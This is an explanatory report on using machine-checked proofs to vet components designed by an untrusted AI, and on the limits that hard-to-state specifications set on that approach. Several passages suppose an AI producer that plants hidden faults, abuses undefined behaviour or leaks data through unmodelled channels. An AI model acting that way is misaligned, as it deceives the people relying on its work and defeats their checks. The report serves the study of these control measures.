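# Formal verification of AI-designed components as a route to safe AGI, and its limits when the specification is hard to state

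## Verification, validation and the idea of checking what an AI builds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or other engineered system meets a written specification. Engineers developed it for chips and small, critical pieces of software. Some AI safety researchers now want to apply it when deciding whether to use something an AI has built.

An AI system that designs software better than any of its users might give them a program to run the valves of a water-treatment plant. They have to decide whether to install it, but they can't understand the design well enough to judge it from the code, and nobody has established that the AI would explain it honestly. The proposal is to require the AI to also deliver a proof that the program does what its users specified, in a form that lets a machine check every step. If the proof fails the check, the users discard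 the program. If it passes, they can rely on the program to meet their specification, even if they don't trust the AI.

In this report, the *component* is what the AI delivers, and the *producer* is the AI that designs it and writes the proof. A *specification* is a precise, formal statement of which outputs the component may give for which inputs. A *formal proof* is an argument in a logical language whose rules are explicit enough for a program, called a *proof checker*, to check each step.

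### A program small enough to prove

A function that returns the larger of two whole numbers is about the smallest component that has all the parts. It takes a and b and sets a result c:

`if a > b then c := a else c := b`

Its specification comes in two halves. The precondition states what must hold before the program runs, here that a and b are whole numbers that fit in 64 bits. The postcondition states what must hold afterwards:

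`c ≥ a and c ≥ b, and (c = a or c = b)`

The part in brackets is needed because, without it, a program that always returned the largest 64-bit number would meet the specification. *Dafny Basics*, a set of notes on a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives the corresponding full postcondition for the minimum of two numbers. By contrast, jbranchaud (2013), a programmer who posted an answer to an exercise in the same language, required only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. The posted program is correct, but its specification would also have accepted a wrong one.

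According to the official guide to Dafny, a postcondition must hold for every call of the function and at every point where the function can return. The usual notation for such a claim comes from the computer scientist Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, where P{Q}R means "if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes". The proof relies mainly on his rule for assignment. Anything that must be true of c after the step `c := a` must already be true of a before it, so one replaces c with a throughout the postcondition and checks whether the result holds.

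1. Suppose a > b. The program sets c to a, and the postcondition becomes: a ≥ a and a ≥ b, and (a = a or a = b). The case assumption gives a ≥ b, and the rest is true of any number.
2. Suppose instead that a ≤ b. The program sets c to b, and the postcondition becomes: b ≥ a and b ≥ b, and (b = a or b = b). The case assumption gives b ≥ a, and again the rest is trivial.
3. Any two whole numbers satisfy either a > b or a ≤ b. The postcondition therefore holds whenever the precondition does.

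This proof is written for a human reader. A formal proof would also spell out the small inferences and cite, for each line, the axiom or earlier lines that justify it. Hoare printed such a proof for a program that divides by repeated subtraction. It runs to twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious", but spelling out each step also makes the proof checkable. His assignment rule is a pattern of symbols, and he noted that it is easy to see whether a given line fits the pattern, which doesn't require understanding the program.

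When a program is wrong, its proof fails at a specific point. The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java programs, includes a function that should return the largest of four numbers, but one branch compares b with c instead of b with d. Given 1, 3, 2 and 4, the function returns 3. The prover reports that it cannot establish the postcondition and points to the return statement in the faulty branch.

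### Why not just test it?

The maximum function takes two 64-bit inputs, so it has 2^128 possible cases, about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers each running a billion tests a second would need some ten trillion years to test them all. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 products at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. Exhaustive testing can take too long even on much faster machines. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, calculate the time needed to test the addition of two 32-bit numbers at a nanosecond per test, which comes to about 585 years (they print 30,000, an arithmetic slip).

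Testers try only a sample of inputs, so they can miss errors. Suppose a function is meant to return the larger of a and b, and does so by computing a − b and returning a if the result is positive and b otherwise. It works on everyday numbers, so someone who tests it on prices or ages will never see a problem. But if a is the largest 64-bit integer and b is −1, the difference doesn't fit in 64 bits. On most machines it wraps round to a negative number, and the function returns −1. Someone who tries to prove the function correct gets stuck almost immediately, at the step from "the computed difference is not positive" to "a ≤ b", because that step is valid for mathematical integers but not for machine integers. Hoare had this sort of error in mind when he made the treatment of overflow an explicit axiom, which a proof has to cite if it depends on it. The fix is either a better program or a stronger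 precondition that limits a and b to values whose difference fits in 64 bits.

Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that the only hope of demonstrating correctness convincingly is to look inside the mechanism. The proof above does this by following the program's two branches with a and b as symbols, so it covers all 2^128 cases in three steps.

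Tests are a reasonable guard against accidental faults, which often show up on many inputs. But an untrusted producer that meant harm could build a component that behaves well everywhere except on a single pair of inputs, and random testing would practically never hit that pair. A proof of the full postcondition rules out this fault and any other violation of the postcondition.

### The product right, and the right product

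Everything so far has been *verification*, which means showing that the component meets its specification. *Validation* means finding out whether a component that meets its specification would serve its intended purpose. The software engineer Barry Boehm put the distinction in 1984 as a pair of questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. A report from the National Academies traces verification to the Latin *veritas*, truth, and validation to *valere*, to be worth.

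The lecture slides *Unification of Verification and Validation Methods* (2005) use a lift's response to a button as their example. Suppose the specification requires the lift to stop at a floor within sixty seconds of someone pressing the button there, and an engineer proves that the controller achieves this from every state the lift can be in. At the end of the working day, the lift always stops at the second floor in time, but it is already full from the floors above, so the people waiting take the stairs. The proof is correct and the controller has no bug, but the specification didn't require the lift to have room for them.

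Pezzè and Young explain why verification and validation need different methods. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a program and its specification, and a machine can do that because both are texts with precise meanings. Validation compares a description with people's actual needs, and a better proof checker would not help with that. It requires human judgement, which brings the chance of misunderstanding and disagreement.

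Hoare's paper says that its techniques can prove a program correct if the user's intentions can be described rigorously, and all this depends on that condition. His division program shows how easily part of an intention can be left out. The theorem states that when the program finishes, the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, but the theorem remains true because P{Q}R covers only runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates, and he called the property he had proved necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A hurried reader could easily take "formally proved" to mean more than that.

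### Hard to find, easy to check

The whole strategy rests on an asymmetry. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity. Checking one takes patience, which computers have in any quantity.

In a proof about a loop, the step that takes ingenuity is finding an *invariant*, a statement that stays true after each pass. In Hoare's division program the invariant is x = r + y × q, and once someone has written it down, the rest of the proof is routine. The program starts with r = x and q = 0, so the invariant holds at the start. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves r + y × q unchanged. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, and that condition together with the invariant is the postcondition. The invariant is easy to guess for a division routine, but it may not be for a large program.

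Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Pezzè and Young point out that almost every interesting question about a program's behaviour contains this problem, so no algorithm can settle every case. A program can still check any given proof, because the proof is a finite list of lines and the checker stops after comparing each with the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, contrast searching for a proof with recognising one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, while the checker for Metamath, a system in which people have formalised thousands of theorems, is 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

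Someone who receives a component from an AI can check its proof without knowing the AI's motives, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. A sound checker will reject a good component if the AI failed to find a proof, which is a waste, but it will not accept one that violates the specification.

### From packet filters to AGI

The scheme of making an untrusted author supply the proof is older than the worry about AI. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set it out in 1997 for computers that have to run code from strangers. The usual remedy was a cryptographic signature, and Necula thought it weak, since it shows only who wrote the code and trusted people also make errors or occasionally act maliciously. In his scheme the computer that will run the code, the consumer, first publishes a safety policy, which is a specification of what foreign code may do. The producer writes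 the code and marks the invariants of its loops. A small program then turns the code and the policy into a single logical formula, built so that if the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The consumer works out the formula afresh from the code it has received and checks that the enclosed proof is a proof of that formula. (Necula calls this last step "validation"; in Boehm's terms it belongs to verification.)

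An attacker cannot get code that violates the policy past the check by tampering. Changing the code generally changes the formula, so the old proof no longer proves it. If someone alters the code and proof together and the check still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applies the method to packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on incoming network traffic to pick out the packets an application wants. It reports that a one-time check of each filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the filter ran with no further checks. The filters were about ten times faster than equivalent ones in the standard system of the time, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. However, the filters were small and hand-written in assembly language, and the policy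 was narrow. It restricted which memory a filter could touch and ruled out loops, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed.

The code's producer had to generate the proofs, and Necula and Lee identified this as the main practical difficulty. Necula doubted that his method of finding proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, but he hoped that compilers might one day produce them as they translated the code.

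Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, divide the work of building verified software into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI may do every step except writing the specification, which people do with AI assistance. The AI also does not control the proof checker. They apply the scheme to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and argue that proof is the only way to control it. The later Guaranteed Safe AI framework generalises the approach by adding an explicit mathematical model of the world around the component.

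Between 1997 and 2023, the specifications grew much more than the method did. Necula needed to specify that code reads only the memory it may read. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that will not run without a proof of safety, which requires a formal statement of what safe means. They suggest starting with easier cases, and say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That may be true, but a system that met this specification would still admit a thief with a stolen password.

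The strategy is most plausible for *bounded* components, whose design is complete before anyone uses them and whose inputs and outputs people can list. A packet filter, for example, receives a packet and accepts or rejects it. A multiplier, a compiler and a valve controller are also bounded, though a compiler may be very large. An AI assistant with an internet connection and a budget is not, because its output might be almost anything and people care about what happens afterwards. Dijkstra observed that if each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability p^N. A system of a thousand parts, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, therefore has only about a 37 per cent chance of being correct, which is a reason to prove the parts correct rather than merely trust them. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, however, goes well beyond bounded parts, since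 they want any AGI that people deploy to consist of proof-carrying code itself.

How much safety can people get if they accept only bounded components whose proofs pass checking from a capable but untrusted AI? What happens to this strategy when nobody can write down the specification?

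## Choosing a component and writing its specification

Someone who wants to use an untrusted AI in this way first has to decide which components to ask it for, and can compare candidates by where their specifications would come from. The easiest component to specify is a faster replacement for an existing program or circuit, because it only has to do the same thing as the original. A component defined by a published standard is the next easiest. For some components, experts can state a property that the design must have, such as never reading memory outside its own or never giving away a key. Components are harder to specify when people judge them by their physical effects, such as whether a tank overflows or an aircraft stops before the end of the runway. The hardest are those whose purpose nobody knows how to state formally.

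### Matching code that already works

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rewrites parts of it to make it run faster. LLVM, an open-source framework that many compilers are built on, applies many such rewrites. Each one is a natural component to ask an AI for, because it is small and the code it replaces serves as its specification.

In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) express a rewrite as PRE ⊨ LHS ⇒ RHS, where LHS is the old fragment, RHS is its replacement, and PRE is the precondition for swapping them. One of their examples is the test (x / y) · y ≤ x, where the division drops any remainder. The test is always true, so the compiler can replace the division, multiplication and comparison with the constant `true`.

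But what if y is zero? In LLVM, division by zero is *undefined behaviour*, which means that the rules of the language put no limit on what happens next. The old fragment is undefined at y = 0 and the new one returns `true`, so the two are not equal, and a specification that demanded equality would rule out a perfectly good rewrite. LLVM also has a milder form of undefinedness. If an addition carries a flag promising that it won't overflow, and it overflows anyway, the result is a marker value called *poison*, which spreads to whatever the program computes from it. The relation that compiler engineers actually prove is *refinement*. A new fragment refines an old one if, for every input:

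- where the old fragment triggers undefined behaviour, the new one may do anything;
- where the old fragment returns poison, the new one may return poison or any other value, but must not trigger undefined behaviour;
- where the old fragment returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value and must not trigger undefined behaviour.

If the old code has neither kind of undefinedness, refinement is the same as equality.

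The freedom in the first clause is harmless for a compiler writer, since a correct program never reaches those inputs, but an untrusted producer could abuse it. If an old routine divides by zero on an input nobody thought of, a replacement that deletes files on that input still refines it. Anyone who uses an old program as a specification should therefore first find out where that program is undefined and specify what the new one must do there.

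Liao and colleagues built Trivet, a tool in which a language model (OpenAI's gpt-5.5) tries either to prove that a rewrite is a refinement or to find an input that shows it isn't. The model writes the proof or counterexample in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and Lean's small core program checks it. They ran Trivet on 148 transformations from LLVM's public repository, some of which they had generalised to cover integers of any width. Trivet proved all 74 valid transformations and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones.

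LLVM developers normally use a different tool, Alive2, which turns both fragments into one large logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver. Alive2 is much faster on easy cases, taking less than a second where Trivet took a median of nearly eight minutes, but it performs poorly on multiplication and division. On the division test above, with 32-bit numbers, Alive2 had not finished after two hours, while Trivet produced a proof in 339 seconds. A Lean proof can also cover all integer widths at once, whereas Alive2 needs a separate run for each.

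The worked example of a loop in the same paper is a close relative of Hoare's division program. The old code divides n by a, then keeps subtracting b from the result and counts the subtractions. The new code divides n once by the product a · b. PRE requires that this product is not zero and fits in 64 bits. Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times, which leaves any later passes unchecked. The Lean proof uses an invariant instead. If the loop has made q subtractions and x remains, then

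`q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a · b)⌋`

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each pass adds 1 to q and takes 1 from ⌊x / b⌋, so the sum stays the same. When the loop stops, x is smaller than b, ⌊x / b⌋ is zero, and q is the answer. The saving can be huge: with a = b = 1 the old code makes n subtractions and the new code makes one division. PRE also excludes b = 0, the case in which Hoare's program ran forever.

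A proof of refinement covers what the code computes but not how fast it runs. A rewrite that multiplied a result by one a thousand times would still refine the original. LLVM's maintainers accept an optimisation only if it also improves performance, and *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) describes how developers show this separately, with a tool that predicts how many processor cycles a piece of code will need. The new component is wanted for its speed, but because the prediction is only an estimate, the evidence for its speed is weaker than the evidence for its correctness. For safety, correctness should have the stronger evidence, because a slow rewrite does little harm.

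A replacement that provably matches an old program also reproduces its faults, such as rounding a tax bill the wrong way. But users have had years to find out whether the old program serves its purpose, and what they learned applies to the replacement as long as they use it for the same purpose in the same environment.

### Designs that machines found

Engineers have used *superoptimisers*, programs that search for shorter or faster code equivalent to a given fragment, for decades. The best-known recent example is AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) described in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. AlphaDev builds a sorting routine one processor instruction at a time, like moves in a game, and receives a reward for correct output and low running time. The search targeted very short lists because routines that sort long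 lists repeatedly call routines that sort short ones. AlphaDev found a program of 17 instructions for three elements, where the best human version had 18, and one of 42 instead of 46 for five elements. A brute-force search through about 10^32 programs then showed that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three elements.

One of the savings shows how much can hang on a precondition. The standard routine for three values A, B and C first puts B and C in order. The rest of it computes three outputs:

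`min(A, B, C)`, then `max(min(A, C), B)`, then `max(A, C)`

AlphaDev replaced the first output with min(A, B). By that point B is no larger than C, so the two expressions are equal and the routine needs one instruction fewer. The condition B ≤ C is PRE in the notation of the compiler rewrites. Suppose an engineer copies the improved fragment into a program that hasn't put B and C in order, and the values are A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1. The fragment returns 2, 3, 2, losing the 1 and duplicating the 2. The original fragment would have returned 1, 3, 2, which is out of order but contains all the data.

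AlphaDev judged correctness by running each candidate program on test inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. For three elements, Mankowitz and colleagues describe the tests as all unsorted sequences of that length. Such testing can be as good as a proof. A program that only compares and moves values handles 3, 1, 2 the same way as 300, 100, 200, because only the order of the inputs matters. Three values have just thirteen possible orderings, including ties, so a program that sorts all thirteen correctly will sort any three values correctly.

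That argument doesn't extend to another of AlphaDev's designs, a routine that decodes integers from a compact format Google uses for stored data, because its output depends on individual bits. Mankowitz and colleagues tested the new decoder on 80 inputs covering the common cases, and it was roughly three times as fast as the human one. Those tests would probably miss a fault planted on one unusual input, so a proof of equivalence would have added more here than for the other component.

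The sorting routines are now part of LLVM's standard C++ library, the first change to that code in over a decade. They were up to 70 per cent faster on sequences of five elements and about 1.7 per cent faster on sequences of more than 250,000, where the short sorts are only the innermost part of the work.

Equivalence checking is routine for circuits. An engineer feeds the same inputs to the old and new circuits and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes this gate output 1. If it proves that there is none, the circuits are equivalent. For example, suppose someone proposes replacing a circuit that computes (a and b) or (a and not b) with a wire carrying a. The two designs agree on all four combinations of a and b, so the wire can replace the gates. Real circuits have far too many combinations to list, so the solver has to handle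 them symbolically.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, rewrote an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. Google required verification that the rewritten circuit still computed the same function, and its chip designers confirmed the result. Google's own design tools found the same saving at a later stage, which makes the gain harder to credit to the AI. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported that its next generation of chips includes a circuit AlphaEvolve proposed, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called the design counterintuitive. Equivalence checking is most useful for designs like that, because reviewers can't rely on their intuition to judge them.

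AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code at the core of most modern language models by 32 per cent. During the search, it compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The machine-designed components in these examples were checked by tests, conventional verification or expert review, while the Lean proofs from Trivet cover rewrites that LLVM's developers already had. There seems to be no technical obstacle to proving machine-designed code of this size correct in Lean.

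A careful choice of interface can remove most of the need for a specification. AlphaEvolve also wrote a function that helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run a given job, and it recovered about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. The existing scheduler first picks out the machines that have room for the job, and the function only ranks those. A bad ranking can waste capacity, but it can't put a job on a machine that is too small for it. An untrusted AI could still misuse the ranking, for example to steer certain jobs to certain machines, so people would need to consider whether they could accept every possible ranking.

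### A sort from a blank page

If no trusted sorting routine existed, someone would have to write down what sorting is. Call the input list x and the output list y. Write |y| for the length of y and y[i] for the element at position i, counting from 0. The obvious specification is that the output is in order:

`for all i, j with 0 ≤ i < j < |y|:  y[i] ≤ y[j]`

A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so nothing in it can be out of order. The natural repair is to add a second condition:

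`|y| = |x|`

Now a program can count the inputs and return that many zeros. Someone might next require y to contain the same values as x, but if "the same values" only means that each value in one list occurs somewhere in the other, the program may turn 1, 2, 2 into 1, 1, 2. What the specification needs is that y is a rearrangement of x. Write count(v, x) for the number of times the value v occurs in x. Then:

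`for every value v:  count(v, y) = count(v, x)`

If the input is 3, 1, 3, the output must contain two 3s, one 1 and nothing else. The empty list fails because it has no 3s, and 0, 0, 0 fails because it has three 0s. The condition on length is now redundant, because the length of a list is the sum of its counts.

For a list of numbers, requiring y to be in order and to be a rearrangement of x permits exactly one output, so the producer has no choice over the result. The first element of y must be the smallest number in x, since every number in x occurs in y and none may come before a smaller one. Once that number is removed from both lists, the same argument fixes the second element, and so on. But if a program sorts customer records by surname, two people named Smith may come out in either order, unless the specification also requires records with equal keys to keep their original order.

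Even for a list of numbers, the sorting specification covers only the result. A program that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order meets it. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. A program could also meet the specification while filling the computer's memory with copies of the list or sending the list to a stranger.

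To rule these out, the specification has to mention them. Slides from the Lean project contain a small example by Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, about a program that reads a value and does some arithmetic that should leave it unchanged. The specification refers to the memory before and after the run, m and m′, and to a list es of everything the program has exchanged with the outside. Slightly simplified, it reads:

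`m′ = m, and for some value v:  es = [IN v] and a = v`

In words, the memory is unchanged, the program's only communication with the outside is to read one value v, and the variable a ends up holding v. If the program also sent v somewhere, es would have another entry and the proof would fail. But the proof covers only what the model records, so if the model doesn't record time, a program could still leak information by varying the length of its pauses.

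A specification can also limit running time, usually by limiting the number of steps. For sorting a list of n elements, it might allow at most some constant times n log n comparisons, which excludes a program that tries every arrangement. How long those steps take depends on the processor and what else it is running. Mankowitz and colleagues measured this time on real machines, using a hundred of them for the final comparison.

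### Standards and properties

When a component implements a published standard, a committee has already decided most of what it should do. The specification writer still has to translate the standard's prose into logic, including the passages on optional features and invalid input, which tend to be the least clear. A proof can easily establish something useful without showing that the component meets the full standard.

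The slides from the Lean project report that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean. The converted library passed the test suite, and the AI proved a theorem about it. Without the programming notation, the theorem is:

`if |data| ≤ limit, then decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data`

The theorem holds for all data and every compression level, so anyone can compress a file with this library and decompress it again without losing data. But a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, as would a pair that used a private format no other program could read. The standard for zlib's format defines which sequences of bytes are valid and what data each one represents. A specification based on it would require the decompressor to follow that definition and the compressor to produce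 a valid sequence that represents its input. The test suite gives some evidence on these points, but only for the files in it. Even the full standard would not guarantee a small output, because the format allows a compressor to store data uncompressed.

Standards for cryptographic algorithms are often closer to formal, because they set out the arithmetic step by step. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in the programming language Rust and verifying the code in Lean. Its engineers keep adding versions tuned to particular processors, and they adapt the proofs as the code changes. This suits an AI producer very well. The code may become as strange as the hardware demands while people go on checking it against the same statement of what the algorithm computes. (Signal's messaging protocol is the subject of a larger effort of this kind.)

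Specifying a property such as memory safety requires more invention, because someone has to define it for a particular kind of machine. Roughly, a program is memory-safe if every read or write falls within a block of memory that the program has obtained and not yet released. A formal definition needs a model of memory that includes the blocks, their sizes, and when the program obtains and releases them. The Rust compiler automatically enforces most of what memory safety requires, but programmers can mark some code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves. According to the Lean slides, unsafe code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem, and the conditions that would make it safe are written only in English comments. A team at Google is building Anneal, a tool that lets programmers write those conditions as Lean specifications next to the code.

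One definition of memory safety applies to a great many programs, so experts can justify spending years getting it right. But, as with Necula's packet filters, the property doesn't describe what a particular program is meant to do.

Some properties can't be seen in any single run. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee for people whose records are in a database from which someone publishes statistics. Suppose that M is the publishing program, and D and D′ are two databases that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private, with parameter ε, if for all such pairs and every set O of possible outputs

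`Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]`

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1, so the output reveals very little about whether that person is in the database. Programs achieve this by adding random noise to their answers. The proof of this guarantee is correct, but it assumes the noise is a real number with infinitely many digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which are approximations with gaps between them, and the computer scientist Mironov exploited this difference to break the guarantee.

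SampCert, a Lean project now in use at Amazon, avoids the problem by drawing its noise from distributions over whole numbers. Its proofs run to more than 12,000 lines, and for one kind of noise it is over twice as fast as a common unverified library. The proofs don't determine what ε should be, so the people who commission the component have to decide how much privacy is enough. An ε of 10 satisfies the formula but protects almost nobody, because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000.

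Secrecy of a key is harder still to specify. An encryption component's output has to depend on the key, so the specification can't forbid that dependence. Cryptographers instead define security through a game. An attacker chooses two messages, the component encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The component is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance. An attacker who had worked out the key would win every time, so security in this sense implies that the key stays secret. The definition has to list everything the attacker can observe. If it lists only the encrypted message, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who also measures how long the encryption took, and attackers have recovered keys this way in practice. The proof also usually depends on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

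### What the world has to contribute

That last specification already contains claims about people and machines outside the component. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two researchers in software engineering, worked out in the 1990s how such claims fit together with the rest. Their scheme is one line:

`W, S ⊢ R`

R is the *requirement*, what people want to be true in the world once the component is in use. S is the specification, which may refer only to the signals the component receives and sends at its interface. W is a set of assumptions about how the world behaves regardless of what the component does. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from W and S together.

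Take the valve controller from the water-treatment plant. R is that a tank never overflows. The controller has no direct access to the water, only to a reading from a level sensor and a command line to the inlet valve. S might be: whenever the reading is 90 per cent or more, command the valve to close within one second. W has to fill in the rest:

1. The reading is always within 2 percentage points of the true level.
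2. The valve is fully shut within 10 seconds of the command.
3. The level never rises by more than 0.5 points a second.

When the reading first reaches 90, the true level is at most 92 per cent. The valve is shut at most 11 seconds later, and in that time the level rises by at most 5.5 points, to 97.5, so the tank doesn't overflow. If heavy rain makes the level rise by 1 point a second, the same calculation gives 103 per cent. The tank can then overflow even though the controller still meets S and its proof still passes the checker.

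A proof that the controller meets S is therefore only part of the argument. A second proof has to show that R follows from W and S. A machine can check both proofs, but whether W is true has to be checked by measurement. W and S must also be consistent, because in ordinary logic any conclusion, including R, follows from a contradiction.

The scheme explains why specifications get harder to write from the compiler to the tank. For a compiler rewrite, R is a statement about code, and W contains little beyond the rules of LLVM. For sorting, W is almost empty. For differential privacy, W includes the computer's arithmetic, and for secrecy it includes an attacker who can measure timing. When R is about a tank of water, most of what could go wrong is in W, and no standard or earlier program will list it.

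### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a rainstorm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Jackson used the accident to illustrate his scheme, in a simplified form. The aircraft's software must allow reverse thrust, in which the engines push backwards to slow the aircraft, when the aircraft is on the ground and never in the air. In Jackson's version:

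- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- W: the wheel sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available exactly when the wheel sensors send pulses.

R follows from W and S in two steps, and the software met S. But on a runway covered in water, tyres can slide without turning (aquaplaning). The second half of W was therefore false, and reverse thrust was unavailable while the aircraft was moving on the runway.

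This makes the logic clear, but the real conditions were different. The A320 had three ways to slow down on the ground, each with its own test. The struts in the table are the shock absorbers of the two main landing-gear legs, and each needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress.

| Means of braking | Condition in the software | When it took effect, after the first wheel touched |
|---|---|---|
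| Spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift) | both struts compressed, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots | fully raised after 11 seconds |
| Reverse thrust | both struts compressed | full power after 14 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | wheels on both legs turning fast enough | began after about 13 seconds |

Reverse thrust thus depended on the struts and not on the wheel sensors. The pilots expected a sudden change of wind and a crosswind, so they came in about 20 knots faster than normal and tilted the aircraft to the right. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the left strut didn't compress until nine seconds and 755 metres later. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* gives the same delay and attributes it to the very light touchdown. In terms of the scheme,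 the false assumption was that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both legs. Aquaplaning also contributed, mainly later, by weakening the braking on the last stretch of the runway.

The aircraft left the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots. After the left leg came down, it had slowed by an average of about 1.9 metres per second every second. Had it slowed at that rate from the first touch, at 170 knots, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop, and it had 2,030. The calculation is rough and the margin is too thin to prove that the delay caused the crash, but the nine seconds clearly mattered.

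The investigators nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots, the instruments displayed it, and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. The investigators listed the design of the braking logic among the factors that affected the crew's actions, and noted that the pilots could not override it. Accounts that blame the crash on a software condition alone leave out most of this.

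Any condition the engineers chose would have been wrong in some landing. The software had to allow braking on the ground and prevent it in the air, and it could tell the two situations apart only by the struts and wheels. The right strut compressed at the first touch, so if the software had accepted either strut instead of both, the spoilers and reverse thrust would have been available nine seconds earlier. But an aircraft that touches the runway with one leg may bounce or climb away again, and raising the spoilers then could drop it onto the ground. A proof checker could have confirmed that the software implemented either version, but choosing between them required knowing how aircraft land in bad weather.

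## Testing whether the specification says what was meant

No proof could have settled the choice between the two versions of the Airbus's braking logic, because a proof connects one formal text with another, and what people want from an aircraft's brakes isn't a formal text. Someone could describe what people want more fully and prove that the specification follows from that description, but the description would also be a specification, open to the same doubt. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) drew the general conclusion in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that some step between requirements and programs has to be informal, because requirements are informal and programs are formal.

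People who can't tell whether a specification is right by reading it can often tell whether a particular consequence of it is right. The usual methods for testing a specification therefore derive consequences that people can judge, such as an output, a scenario or a theorem stated in plain words.

### Good outputs and bad ones

The easiest test is to check whether the specification accepts outputs known to be right and rejects outputs known to be wrong. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for finding the largest number in a list that accepts any result of zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it. The table compares that condition with two better ones.

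| Condition on the result | 7 for the list 5, 3, 7 (right) | 0 for 5, 3, 7 (wrong) | 8 for 5, 3, 7 (wrong) | −3 for −5, −3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| at least as large as every number in the list | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| the same, and the result is in the list | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Checking a condition against wrong outputs can show that it is too weak, and checking it against right outputs can show that it is too strong. The condition "at least 0" fails both checks. For the list −5, −3, no right answer satisfies it, so any output that does is wrong.

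A check called Post2Exe automates the comparison. It compiles a postcondition into a small program that returns yes or no, then runs it on outputs known to be right and wrong. Vempaty and colleagues applied it to their own system, in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the program and the proof. They started with 1,316 programs that were probably right, because the verifier had accepted their proofs and they had passed hidden tests. Only 535, or 41 per cent, passed a set of four checks that included Post2Exe and a test of the preconditions. Most of the failures were therefore presumably due to the specifications, many of which would have accepted worse programs than the ones the model wrote.

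When wrong outputs are hard to think up, engineers can generate them by planting faults in a program they trust. They delete a line, swap two variables or change a + to a −, then check whether the altered program still meets the specification. If it does, either the change was harmless or the specification has a gap, and a person has to find out which. In the function that returns the larger of a and b, for example, changing `c := b` to `c := b + 1` would expose a postcondition that doesn't require c to equal one of the inputs (leaving overflow aside). But planted faults tend to resemble programmers' slips. A producer that meant harm would look for other gaps, such as a side effect that nobody put in the model.

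For a large system, the known good behaviour can come from software that people already use. Keagan McClelland, an engineer, is writing a Lean version of parts of Bitcoin's rules. He compared his version with Bitcoin Core, the main program that enforces those rules, on 100,000 generated inputs. In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin’s 21 Million Limit Doesn’t Enforce Itself* reports that the two never disagreed, though the comparison covered only some of the behaviour of transactions. An earlier version of his model relied on an assumption that most readers would have shared but that was wrong for the real software.

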